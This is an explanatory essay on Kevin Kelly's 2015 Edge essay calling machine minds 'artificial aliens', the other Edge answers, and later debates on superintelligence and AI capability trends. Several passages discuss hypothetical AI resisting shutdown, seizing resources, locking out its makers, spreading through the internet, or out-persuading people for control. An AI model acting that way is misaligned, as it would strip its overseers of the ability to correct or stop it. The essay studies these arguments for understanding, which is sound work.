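# Kevin Kelly's "Call Them Artificial Aliens": the 2015 case for valuing machine minds that differ from ours

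## What did Kevin Kelly argue in "Call Them Artificial Aliens"?

*Call Them Artificial Aliens* is a short essay on artificial intelligence by the American technology writer Kevin Kelly. It appeared on the website Edge.org in January 2015 as one of 186 answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Kelly argued that such machines will think differently from people, and that most of their value lies in this difference. He used "artificial alien" to mean a machine mind that thinks in ways no human or animal does.

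Kelly is an editor and essayist, not an AI researcher. According to the *Biography* on his website, he left university after a year, spent most of the 1970s as a photographer in remote parts of Asia, and edited the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990. He was then the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired* from 1992 to 1999. His 1994 book *Out of Control* is about machines and economies becoming more like living things, and much of his writing on AI also uses biological terms, such as species and taxonomies of mind. He says he is best known for "radical optimism".

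The question came from John Brockman, the literary agent who edited Edge. Each year he asked scientists and writers one question, posted their short answers, and then published them as a book. The 2015 question responded to a current controversy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had recently published *Superintelligence*, about what happens when machines surpass people in general intelligence, and in December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Brockman cited both men when he posed the question in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He also told contributors they had had enough of science fiction, and asked what AIs might want for themselves, including civil rights.

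In that controversy, human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meant AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, is a mind that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Some leading researchers took these ideas seriously by then. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. The median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050. Kelly uses neither term in his essay.

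### The argument

Kelly begins by arguing that people wrongly think intelligence comes in one kind because they happen to be the only sentient species on their planet. In his view, human intelligence is already a "society of intelligences", a bundle of abilities that covers only a small part of what is possible. The full range of ways a mind could work is usually called the space of possible minds. The phrase goes back to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, and *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) surveys later attempts to map that space.

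Kelly concludes from this that human thinking cannot truly handle many unrelated kinds of problems, so it is not general-purpose. We call it general because it solves more kinds of problems than the other minds we have met. He expects that as we build more minds, we will come to see human thinking as one species of thinking among many.

Kelly cites the AIs of 2014 as evidence that other species of intelligence had already arrived. They could play chess, drive a car or describe a photograph, tasks people once thought only humans could do, and they did them in unhuman ways. His main example is face recognition. Given a photo of anyone on earth, he writes, Facebook could pick that person out of some 3 billion people online, which no human brain could do. He adds that people are notoriously bad at statistical thinking, so engineers build machines that are good at it. Part of the appeal of self-driving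 cars, he argues, is that they won't drive like humans, who are easily distracted.

Kelly also argues that in a connected world "thinking different is the source of innovation and wealth", and that being smart is not enough. He expects commercial incentives to put cheap machine intelligence into everything people make, but he expects a bigger payoff from entirely new ways of thinking. He believes the most important machines will be those that think what humans can't. Their ways of thinking need not be faster, greater or deeper than ours, and some will be simpler.

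Kelly says, for example, that we will probably need other intelligences beside our own to explain quantum gravity, dark energy and dark matter. Later questions may require minds even less like ours, and we may have to build intermediate minds first to help design them. He imagines problems so deep that solving them takes hundreds of species of mind, much as some discoveries now take hundreds of human minds.

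Kelly expects people to find it hard to accept an alien intelligence's answers, as they already did with mathematical proofs done by computer, and he thinks dealing with such minds will take a new skill. He is unsure whether we will contact extraterrestrials in the next 200 years, but almost 100% certain that we will manufacture an alien intelligence by then. He predicts that meeting it will make people ask what humans are for. His first answer is that humans are for inventing kinds of intelligence that biology could not evolve.

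### Where the steps are weak

Several of these steps support less than the next one needs.

A small corner of the space of possible minds could still hold a very general mind. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who shares Kelly's view that human minds occupy a tiny part of that space, gives the example of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. One such machine uses only 22 instructions, so a tiny design can handle an enormous range of problems. Yampolskiy himself counts humans among the minds with general intelligence. Kelly had a reply of sorts in *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He doubts that intelligence is the same thing as computation, since the internet is computationally larger than a brain without being intelligent "in the way we crave". He may well be right, but his claim that human thinking is "not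 general at all" still depends on a forecast of what future minds will show us.

A different mechanism also probably doesn't make a different kind of thinking. Facebook's system recognized faces, as people do, but vastly more of them. A car that never gets distracted does what an attentive driver does. Kelly distinguishes machines that do what we do, only better, from machines that do what we can't do at all, and the car belongs to the first kind, which he considers less important. Face recognition is a harder case, because at 3 billion faces a difference of scale might become a difference of kind. Kelly seems to think it does, but he doesn't argue for it.

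Some of the best counterexamples are in Kelly's own earlier writing. In *Inevitable Minds*, a Technium post from April 2009, he describes how rock ants measure a nest site in total darkness. An ant lays a scent trail at random across the floor, then makes further runs and counts how often it crosses the trail. Fewer crossings mean a larger floor. A person with a tape measure would get roughly the same area by a different method. Kelly also reports that apes, whales and birds evolved a similar style of intelligence independently, and that all creatures seem to share a core of learning, memory and decision-making. He also describes 20Q, a program that plays twenty questions. It had learned from over 70 million games with people, and its answers reflected what people in general think.

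In 2015, Kelly concedes that some traits of human thinking will be common in other minds, as common as bilateral symmetry and tubular guts are in biology. Most animal species have both, so this is a larger concession than it looks, even though he expects other traits to be far outside anything we have evolved.

The word "alien" is also ambiguous. In the 2009 post, Kelly called a ten-dollar calculator an alien intelligence, smarter than its owner at mathematics. If a calculator counts, his 200-year forecast came true decades before he made it, and nobody had to rethink what humans are for. The end of the essay relies on a much stronger sense, in which an alien is a mind as strange to us as an extraterrestrial and important enough to unsettle our beliefs and goals. Chess programs and face recognition are evidence only for aliens in the weaker sense.

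Even if a machine does think in a new way, that difference alone doesn't make it valuable. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind whose favorite number is N, copying it with N + 1 as the favorite, and repeating this forever. All these minds differ, but the change in favorite number doesn't make the next one any more valuable. Kelly needs a way to select the useful strange minds from the rest, and the only one he gives is commercial incentives.

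An example from his October 2014 *Wired* article, which History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World* quotes at length, better illustrates how the value might arise. Researchers at IBM loaded the company's Watson system with online recipes, nutritional data and research on flavor compounds. Watson then came up with dishes that Kelly thought humans were unlikely ever to have imagined, including a Swiss-Thai asparagus quiche. Human chefs cooked them, and diners found out which were good. Watson gave people a wider range of dishes to choose from, which is a real benefit, but it depends on people being able to judge the result.

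Physicists may lack a theory of quantum gravity because they lack the data or because human thought is too limited, and Kelly gives no reason for suspecting the limits of thought. If an alien mind produced a theory, people would have to decide whether to believe it. Yampolskiy gives a formal version of this worry, arguing that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and so could never fully understand minds that have far more. But people can test a prediction without understanding the mind that made it. The trouble Kelly foresees should be worst where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it.

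### What the essay leaves out

Kelly says that synthetic aliens will bring "the same benefits and challenges" as contact with extraterrestrials, but he names no danger. He never mentions superintelligence, extinction or loss of control, although Brockman had framed the question around the possible end of humanity. Lines such as his statement that new thinking need not be faster, greater or deeper suggest that he thinks human likeness is the wrong measure of a machine mind, but he does not criticize any benchmark or tell researchers to stop aiming at human-level AI.

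Kelly's optimism does not follow from his premise. Yampolskiy starts from a similar view of the range of possible minds, but he expects that studying it will show how inhuman most possible minds are and how dangerous it would be to put them in charge of humanity.

Kelly had publicly answered the arguments about AI's danger two months earlier. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, an Edge conversation of November 14, had dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a religious myth expressed in technical terms. Kelly commented on the conversation and posted his comment on his blog as *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*. He wrote that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially but its intelligence, as far as anyone could measure, was not, which left decades to adjust. He expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. He thought an AI reprogramming itself to lock its makers out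 was the least likely of many scenarios, and he could not see what it would gain. He also argued that having to teach ethics to machines would improve our own.

MIRI replied within days that an AI would gain a good deal, because whatever its goal, it is more likely to achieve that goal if nobody can change it. None of Kelly's four points depends on AIs thinking unlike people. In the winter of 2014–15 he argued separately for not fearing AI and, in the Edge essay, for valuing alien minds. He combined the two arguments in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", dated April 2017 in *Articles*, the list on his website.

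### Earlier and later versions

Most of the ideas in the essay were years old. Kelly posted *A Taxonomy of Minds* on The Technium in February 2007, according to Yampolskiy's reference list. It names 29 kinds of mind, from a super-fast human mind to a "Borg" made of smaller minds, and Yampolskiy fairly remarks that it is just a list. Its underlying principle is that a mind that does better in some dimensions does worse in others. Kelly then still expected many machine minds to be general intelligences, some of them superior to ours in many ways, but by 2015 he was denying that even the human mind is general.

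*The Landscape of Possible Intelligences* followed in September 2008 and explains the odd remark about intermediate minds in the Edge essay. Kelly pictures the types of intelligence as a rugged landscape in which each hill is a type, and height is how well a mind has perfected that type. A mind that keeps improving may climb to the top of its own hill and get stuck there, unable to cross to a higher one. More power doesn't help, because the obstacle is the type of mind. Other kinds of mind, less perfected but more nimble, might get across. Kelly admits that nobody knows what the landscape looks like, or whether humans are clever enough to design a mind greater than their own, and he guesses that there will be "millions and billions" of types. That December, he proposed that human minds may be followed by a sort of rainforest of many types of mind, rather than the same mind made bigger and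 faster, as most people pictured (quoted in Battelle Media, 2008).

Kelly's answer to the January 2009 Edge question contains the 2015 thesis almost word for word. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2009) wrote that AI would do the most good by being unlike human minds, "since we already have plenty of those around". This argument from scarcity is better than the one in the later essay. But in the same paragraph he wrote that AI would change everything through its presence everywhere, in vending machines and shoes, rather than through its intelligence or variety. By the 2014 *Wired* article, he had reversed this ranking and called alien intelligence the "chief virtue" of AIs.

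Kelly reused the Edge text in his 2016 book *The Inevitable*. An excerpt on TED's Ideas site, *Why we need to create AI that thinks in ways...* (2017), combines large parts of it with material from the 2007 taxonomy, the 2009 answer and the *Wired* article. In 2015 Kelly wrote that existing systems' thinking "is not like human thinking", which the excerpt softens to "already somewhat unlike" it. The excerpt also replaces the example of Facebook and its 3 billion faces with Google's photo service, which could find every bicycle in Kelly's 130,000 snapshots. Kelly adds that some computer proofs are so complex that only computers can check every step, and that not all mathematicians accept them as proofs. He also broadens the Edge essay's claim that human thinking is not general, now saying that "all cognition is specialized".

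## How did others in the 2015 Edge collection answer?

Brockman sent each year's question to about 200 people, according to Livio's *Intelligent Machines* (2015). Edge counted 186 responses for 2015, totaling 131,500 words. The Marginalian (2015) counted 192 thinkers in its review of the book version. Four answers have two or three authors, which adds five people and explains most of the gap.

Omohundro (2015) wrote in *Edge Essay* that the contributors had not seen one another's responses before submitting their own, so they weren't replying to Kelly or to each other. Some had already argued in public, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Rodney Brooks, who both took part in Edge's discussion of Lanier two months earlier, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. The contributors differ from Kelly mainly on whether machine minds will resemble human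 ones and whether people should worry.

### Machines that nobody can check

Kelly's closest ally is the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman. Arbesman (2015), in *"Naches" from our Machines*, thinks future machines might be very smart and "exceedingly alien", and he recommends that people feel naches, a Yiddish word for the vicarious pride parents take in their children, about them. He points out that we are already grateful for the iPhone without fully knowing how it works, and says we could feel the same about discoveries we can't follow, though he assumes those discoveries will be sound.

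In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan state Kelly's premise in almost the same words. They argue that because machines act like us, we imagine that they think like us, but "they don't think like us at all". Kelly sees this difference as a source of wealth, whereas they see it mainly as a gap in our knowledge. Programmers understand each step they wrote, but the machine takes billions of steps, and nobody can work out its behavior from the program.

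Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main example is lending. An algorithm goes through millions of past applications for small consumer loans, all in the same format, and finds the patterns that marked the loans worth granting. People could hardly read that many, and they would do worse if they did. So far this is much like Kelly's face-recognition example, in which a machine has statistical skills that people lack. But the algorithm depends on having a very large number of similar cases. If the lender instead gives it the loan histories of a few thousand complex businesses, it has far fewer examples, each more complicated, and it soon starts to fail. The range in which such a system works, which they call its comfort zone, is easy to leave and hard to describe.

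Even inside the algorithm's comfort zone, people ask ordinary questions that are hard to answer. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how to do better next year, and the best advice anyone can give is to make the application look more like the successful ones. An executive asks whether an algorithm that works in the United Kingdom will also work in Brazil, and nobody has a satisfying answer. A data scientist asks what further information about borrowers to collect. People would suggest whatever they would find useful themselves, but that may not help a machine that outperforms them and doesn't think as they do. This is the most awkward case for Kelly, because he values machines that think differently from us, and here that difference keeps people from seeing how to improve the machine.

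Some of this is overstated. The lender can rerun the customer's application with less and less debt until the decision changes, try the algorithm on old Brazilian loans, and add a new variable to see whether the predictions improve, all without following the machine's reasoning. But such tests need cases where somebody already knows the right answer, and a lender rarely learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. They also miss conditions that nobody thought to test, which is where the comfort zone matters most.

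Self-driving cars show the same contrast. Kelly sees an advantage in the fact that they won't drive like us. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine one that abruptly leaves the road on a clear, sunny day. We know roughly when to distrust human drivers, such as late at night, after a drink, or while they're holding a phone. Those cues don't help us with a car that fails for reasons a human wouldn't, so it might have fewer accidents overall but give us less warning of them.

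The technology writer Nicholas Carr described a failure of trading software at the firm Knight in his answer, which he also posted on his blog, Rough Type. The software made more than four million deals and ran up $7 billion in errant trades in the 45 minutes before programmers fixed the problem. This seems to have been an ordinary software fault, so it is better evidence that machines act fast than that they think strangely.

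Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't want to give up such machines. They saw a growing interest in algorithms that their creators could understand. Failing that, they thought people might learn to deal with a machine as one intelligent entity deals with another, and develop a robust sense of when to trust it. Kelly expects us to need a new skill very close to this one, but he mentions it only in passing, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan see the lack of it as the present danger. They allow that all-powerful machines may eventually be a worry, but they worry that before then people will hand over decisions that the machines aren't intelligent enough to make.

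### Will the machines be alien at all?

In *You Are What You Eat*, the philosopher of cognitive science Andy Clark (2015) disputes the premise that machine minds will be alien. He accepts that engineers won't know in detail what a learning machine has encoded, but denies that this makes it alien. He argues that a machine must learn about many things to become generally intelligent, and that the largest store of general facts is the words and images people leave online. A machine that makes sense of this material will end up with something like our concepts, and perhaps our emotional and ethical labels too. More data of this kind would make it less alien. It might not even need a human-like body, since the data already contains traces of bodily life.

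Clark calls all this tentative and a little playful. He allows for one real difference, since machines that can see everybody's trails at once may come to model people more as one distributed system than as individuals. He also suspects that such machines might turn on us in familiar ways, but hopes we could avoid this by giving them due respect and freedom.

Clark's argument doesn't apply to the loan algorithm, which learns from standardized forms and doesn't need most human concepts. Clark, Kleinberg and Mullainathan could all be right if narrow systems are strange and broad ones are familiar. That would weaken Kelly's case, because he takes his evidence from narrow systems but forecasts minds strange and important enough to make us rethink our goals.

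The Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli used nearly the same vocabulary as Kelly for a very different view. In *Self-Aware AI*, Dobelli (2015) distinguishes "Humanoid AI", which extends human thinking, from "Alien AI", which thinks in a radically new way. He says Alien AI could conceivably enslave us, but it would have to evolve, because people can't build it. Whatever they make will reflect their own goals and values. Evolution took about two billion years to get from complex cells to human thought, and Dobelli roughly calculates that silicon would need about a million years.

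Dobelli counts face recognition and self-driving cars as humanoid, although Kelly gives both as examples of unhuman thinking. They differ because Dobelli classifies a machine by what it is for and Kelly by how it works. They also disagree about the value of originality. Dobelli writes that in most cases novel solutions are the last thing we want from an AI, and he gives the navigation of nuclear missiles as an example.

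In *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) predicts that thinking machines will be ambitious and hungry for power, as we are. He compares them with governments and corporations, which people designed to serve the common good but which developed goals of their own. These organizations still serve us, imperfectly, and we could not feed seven billion people without them. Hillis expects thinking machines to be like that, "only more so", and says their makers must design them with the values that make us human.

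### What would the machines want?

Kelly writes about how machines will think but doesn't ask what they will want, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, considered the most important question. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) compares two futures a hundred million years away. One is a civilization of "diverse, marvelously strange intelligences", most of them happy most of the time. In the other, most available matter has become paperclips. Yudkowsky would welcome the strange intelligences, much as Kelly would, but thinks we may get them only if the first sufficiently advanced AI has goals that lead to them.

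His argument starts from the philosopher David Hume, who observed in 1739 that statements about what is don't tell us what ought to be. A mind can have a perfectly accurate picture of the world and still have no preference between the two futures, because the preference is extra information. So for any mind that ranks the happy civilization above the paperclips, we can describe a slightly different mind that ranks them the other way round.

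This shows only that such minds are possible. Yudkowsky argues separately that good goals are hard to instill, because we get what we program, which may not be what we want. Suppose engineers train a machine on examples of smiling people, labeled as valuable. While the machine is weak, it makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Once it can build things molecule by molecule, it covers everything in tiny smiling faces, which fits its training just as well. This is a version of the comfort-zone problem in which the machine remains capable after conditions change but no longer seems well-intentioned.

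In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2015) gives a reason to expect trouble from most goals. He argues that most systems will do better at their goals if nobody turns them off, and if they have more computing power, more copies of themselves and more money. Such a machine could act like one of Hillis's without any human-like ambition. Omohundro nevertheless rejects the idea that powerful AIs would be impossible to control, since they must obey the laws of physics and mathematics. He says that even a quantum computer made of the whole universe could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key in the time since the big bang. But a machine might steal a key instead of computing it, and Omohundro himself calls the computing infrastructure of the time "woefully inadequate".

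Stuart Russell proposed addressing the problem through what he called value alignment, which means making an AI's goals fit what people want. He suggested that machines could learn human values by watching people. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee in the morning could learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without coming to want any for itself. This is hard because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, but Russell was fairly hopeful. Books and films hold plenty of data about what people do and what others think of it, and companies have an economic reason to solve the problem before they put robots in homes. A cautious machine could also consult people at length before doing anything serious.

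Russell and Clark rely on much the same human record, but a machine could learn everything people value from that record without caring about those values. Someone would have to design it to serve them.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded two organizations that study catastrophic risks. In *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, Tallinn (2015) says that people have "rather poor intuitions" about non-human minds, which makes AI safety hard to popularize. He doesn't predict what machines will want, but he thinks AI researchers should take precautions as the Manhattan Project did, whose scientists checked before the first nuclear test whether the explosion could burn up the atmosphere. If Kelly is right that we have met only a small fraction of the possible minds, then our intuitions about the rest are probably poor, as Tallinn says, including the intuition that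 they will be good for us.

The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with Yudkowsky that goals are separate from intelligence, and concluded that the fears are a waste of emotional energy. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argues that people who imagine robots taking over are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection gave some humans a taste for domination, and machines have no such history. This is a good reply to Hillis, who offers little reason for machine ambition beyond his claim that intelligence naturally tends to grow. It doesn't answer Omohundro, who argues that machines would resist being turned off because staying on helps with whatever goal they have. Pinker does consider an AI that pursues one goal at the expense of human safety. He expects engineers to build in safeguards, as they did for table saws and cars, and thinks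 progress will be slow enough to leave plenty of time for correction.

### How much intelligence is there to fear?

Rodney Brooks doubted that the machines of the time were thinking much at all. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) discusses two of Kelly's examples, chess and describing photographs. Chess programs outplayed every human, but they couldn't explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options. An image program could correctly report a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could also mistake a grotesque collage of baby parts for a baby, and it couldn't tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. When a person does such tasks well, we can assume they have broad competence. Brooks thinks fears of runaway AI come from making the same assumption about machines. But somebody who makes that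 assumption may also put the loan algorithm in charge of business lending, so his argument against fearing runaway AI is also a reason to fear that people will trust machines with work they can't do.

Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, objected to treating intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". In *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, Norvig (2015) says he spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he is pretty sure that a mind running a thousand times faster would have failed too. Kelly agrees that speed isn't enough but expects other kinds of mind to succeed where ours fails, whereas Norvig thinks intelligence doesn't help with some problems. Norvig grants that nobody knows how to build large AI systems safely and reliably, and adds that the same is true of large systems without AI. He worries most that machines may displace workers within years,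 whereas earlier revolutions took generations.

The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that if intelligence is a set of solutions to independent problems, there is little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman machine. In his essay, Kelly doesn't draw this conclusion from the variety of intelligence.

### Minds far beyond ours

The physicist Paul Davies took a longer view. He wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "designed intelligence", because he expected engineers to grow neural circuits from genetically modified cells. Davies (2015), in *"Designed Intelligence" (DI)*, predicts that these systems will soon take over their own design and link up so closely that individual selves disappear. He says that almost all the usual questions about AI's opportunities and dangers will then be "transcended", but he doesn't explain how. He also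 expects any intelligence we meet in space to be designed and to have an "incomprehensible agenda", which seems like a reason to keep asking about the dangers.

Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, argues that chemistry limits the size and power of brains but not of computers, so machines may reach insights as far beyond us as string theory is beyond a mouse. He expects machine thinking to be much deeper than ours, whereas Kelly says new kinds of thinking needn't be. Rees also takes seriously the danger that a powerful machine might spread through the internet and treat humans as an encumbrance.

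Whether a contributor expected machine minds to resemble ours is a poor guide to whether that contributor was worried:

| Contributor | Will machine minds resemble ours? | Should people worry? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | Perhaps not at all | No, they should be proud |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | No | Yes, about machines working beyond their competence |
| Clark | Yes, if they learn from human data | A little, about familiar dangers |
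| Dobelli | Yes, for at least a thousand years | Only about relying on them too much |
| Hillis | Yes, in their ambition | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Their goals could be anything | Yes |
| Pinker | Not in their motives | No |
| Rees | No, they will be far deeper | Yes, they may go rogue |

Rees thought that people disagreed mainly about the timescale and hardly about the direction. That doesn't fit this group very well. Yudkowsky says he isn't predicting superintelligence soon. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, also declines to give a date and doubts, as Kelly might, that "human-level" means much for some kinds of machine. He still thinks superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Pinker is calm in large part because he expects AI to arrive slowly, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom would worry even if it did.

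## If machine minds are alien, are fears of superhuman AI mistaken?

In April 2017 Kelly used the variety of minds to argue against fearing an AI takeover, which he had not done in the Edge essay. He published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* in the online magazine Backchannel and on The Technium. It opens with the question he says audiences ask him most often: will computers become so much smarter than us that they take all our jobs and resources, and humans go extinct? Kelly answers that this story rests on assumptions without evidence, which makes belief in it closer to religion than to science. He sets five claims of his own against it and calls them heresies:

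1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires.

Kelly's argument rests mostly on the claim about dimensions. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and says science has no such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks machines are similarly uneven, and says that one that solves a problem we couldn't is only different from us, although we want to call it smarter. He again calls the alienness of these artificial aliens their "chief asset".

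Kelly argues against general minds by extending the trade-off principle from his 2007 taxonomy, which holds that a mind that does many things will do none of them as well as a specialist. He predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

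Kelly also repeats his 2014 point that only the inputs to AI are growing exponentially. He says AIs are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress in AI, Kurzweil replied that AI advances a level at a time and each level takes exponentially more computation. Kelly therefore expects new varieties of mind to multiply, in "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion".

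His other claims are less reassuring. He argues that only human-like tissue could think in a very human way at a useful speed, and that it is cheaper to make a human, which takes nine months. But a dangerous machine wouldn't have to think like a human. He also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be near the maximum. In chess, at least, we know that it isn't, because the best programs no longer lose to people (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*). Kelly is more convincing when he says that research can go only as fast as experiments on cells and particles allow, so no AI could cure cancer just by reading and thinking. This limit would slow many discoveries, but it wouldn't stop a machine from doing harm with what people already know.

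Kelly ends by acknowledging that he could be wrong. He calls superhuman AI "a remote possible existential threat", with a probability greater than zero, and compares it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern city planning. Like the people who worry about it, he thinks we should engineer friendly AIs and instill values in them that match ours.

### Ranking minds without a single scale

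The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied that same year on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* he pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if all five heresies were true. It "only needs to outperform us", so it needn't be human-like or unlimited.

Felten gives the example of playing center field in baseball, which has many dimensions, including running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every center fielder in the major leagues is still vastly better at it than Felten, because each beats him at every component skill. This relation, called dominance, lets us rank some minds without putting all minds on one scale.

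Suppose that three abilities matter, and that we can score each from 0 to 10. These scores are invented:

| Mind | Memory | Planning | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Machine A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Machine B | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Machine C | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Whether the human or machine A ranks higher depends on how much memory matters. The human leads by 16 points to 14 if the abilities count equally, but machine A leads by 23 to 20 if memory counts double. Kelly is right about this pair. But machine B beats the human at everything, so it scores higher with any positive weights, and calling it "smarter than this human" has a clear meaning.

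Machine C is a harder case for Kelly. Its memory is worse than the human's, so it isn't better at everything, and by his reasoning we shouldn't call it superhuman. But if the two fight for control of a company and planning and persuasion decide the outcome, machine C will probably win. It can make up for its weaker memory by writing things down. The human is then like Kelly's squirrel, which remembers acorns far better than we do but has no influence over which forests we cut down.

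So the statement that no single entity will do everything better than us is a prediction about what people will build. It doesn't follow from the concept of intelligence, because having many dimensions doesn't rule out machine B. Kelly's trade-offs don't rule it out either, because they compare a general machine with specialized machines, while the fear is about how a machine would compare with people. A Swiss Army knife slices worse than a chef's knife, but it does nearly everything better than fingernails. Even Bostrom's superintelligence only has to exceed us in virtually all domains, which doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

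A commenter on Felten's post objected that we know which skills a center fielder needs and can measure them, but have no such list for intelligence. That's fair, and it means nobody could ever prove that a machine dominates us at everything. But machine C shows that a machine could be dangerous even without that proof.

The likelihood of a machine like B depends partly on whether abilities improve together. They tend to in people, as even a sympathetic New Atlantis response to Kelly's essay granted. Lewis reports the same pattern in AI models, where those that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so one number summarizes a model's scores fairly well. But people choose the tests, and abilities that nobody tests may lag behind.

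In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel defend Kelly's first claim more carefully than he did. They argue against what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Because there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, two about equally plausible formulas could give the same machine very different intelligence scores.

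They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than us at others, with surprising errors even where it is strong. Like Kelly, they consider this much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at virtually everything. But in their view, intelligence can still be general to the degree that it works across many goals and environments, and a bizarre mistake on one task doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

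They also don't conclude that people can relax. They credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with a warning that anyone who expects AI to act just like us before superintelligence arrives may be caught off guard. A narrow idea of intelligence makes it easier to miss a highly capable system that thinks in unfamiliar ways. Kelly dismisses talk of machines above us because intelligence can't be ranked on a single ladder, but without that ladder we also lose one way of telling that such machines are near.

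### Would an alien mind share our values?

Bostrom had already drawn the opposite conclusion from alienness in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). He argued that an AI could have motives less like ours than a space alien's. The alien would presumably have evolved, so we could expect it to care about things like food, injury and perhaps its companions. An AI needn't care about any of these. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach, and Bostrom thought such a simple goal would be easier to build in than human values. In his view, more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal.

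Bostrom also built on Omohundro's point that most goals give a machine a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. The grain counter could have reason to act against people without being hostile to them, because they could switch it off and they use materials it could use for counting.

This shows that capable minds with terrible goals are possible, as Yudkowsky's Edge answer also did. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, address the separate question of whether engineers would actually produce one. They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals, and that many different inner drives could produce the same good behavior during training. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which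 gave people a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superhuman AI built with methods like today's would want strange things and would kill everyone while getting them.

The analogy is good evidence that training can miss its target, but weaker evidence that it must miss so badly. Most parents still care for their children, which is roughly what natural selection favored. Engineers can also examine and retrain a machine, as evolution never could, but this helps only if they recognize a bad goal while they can still correct it.

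Kelly does not answer this argument in his 2017 essay. He disputes how capable machines will become but says almost nothing about what goals they will have. His wish for machines with values that match ours concedes that they might not have them, because nobody would need to work out how to instill human values in machines that were sure to have them. If these minds are as unlike ours as he says, instilling those values is probably harder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that we struggle to understand even the goals of an octopus, which at least has to find food and a mate, and they consider AI stranger than an octopus.

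### Longer tasks and general machines

Kelly restated his position in *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted nine months later, saying it still held up. He writes that "we have time because there has been no exponential increase in artificial intelligence", disputing "doomers" who, he says, believe AI's intelligence can escalate instantly. He says that even a modest improvement in reasoning takes exponentially more data and computing. He adds that organizations would need five to ten years to absorb the AIs they already had.

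Between the writing and the posting, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a measure that does double at a regular interval. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that typically take a skilled person an hour. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, more than tripling each year.

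Since then the pace has increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

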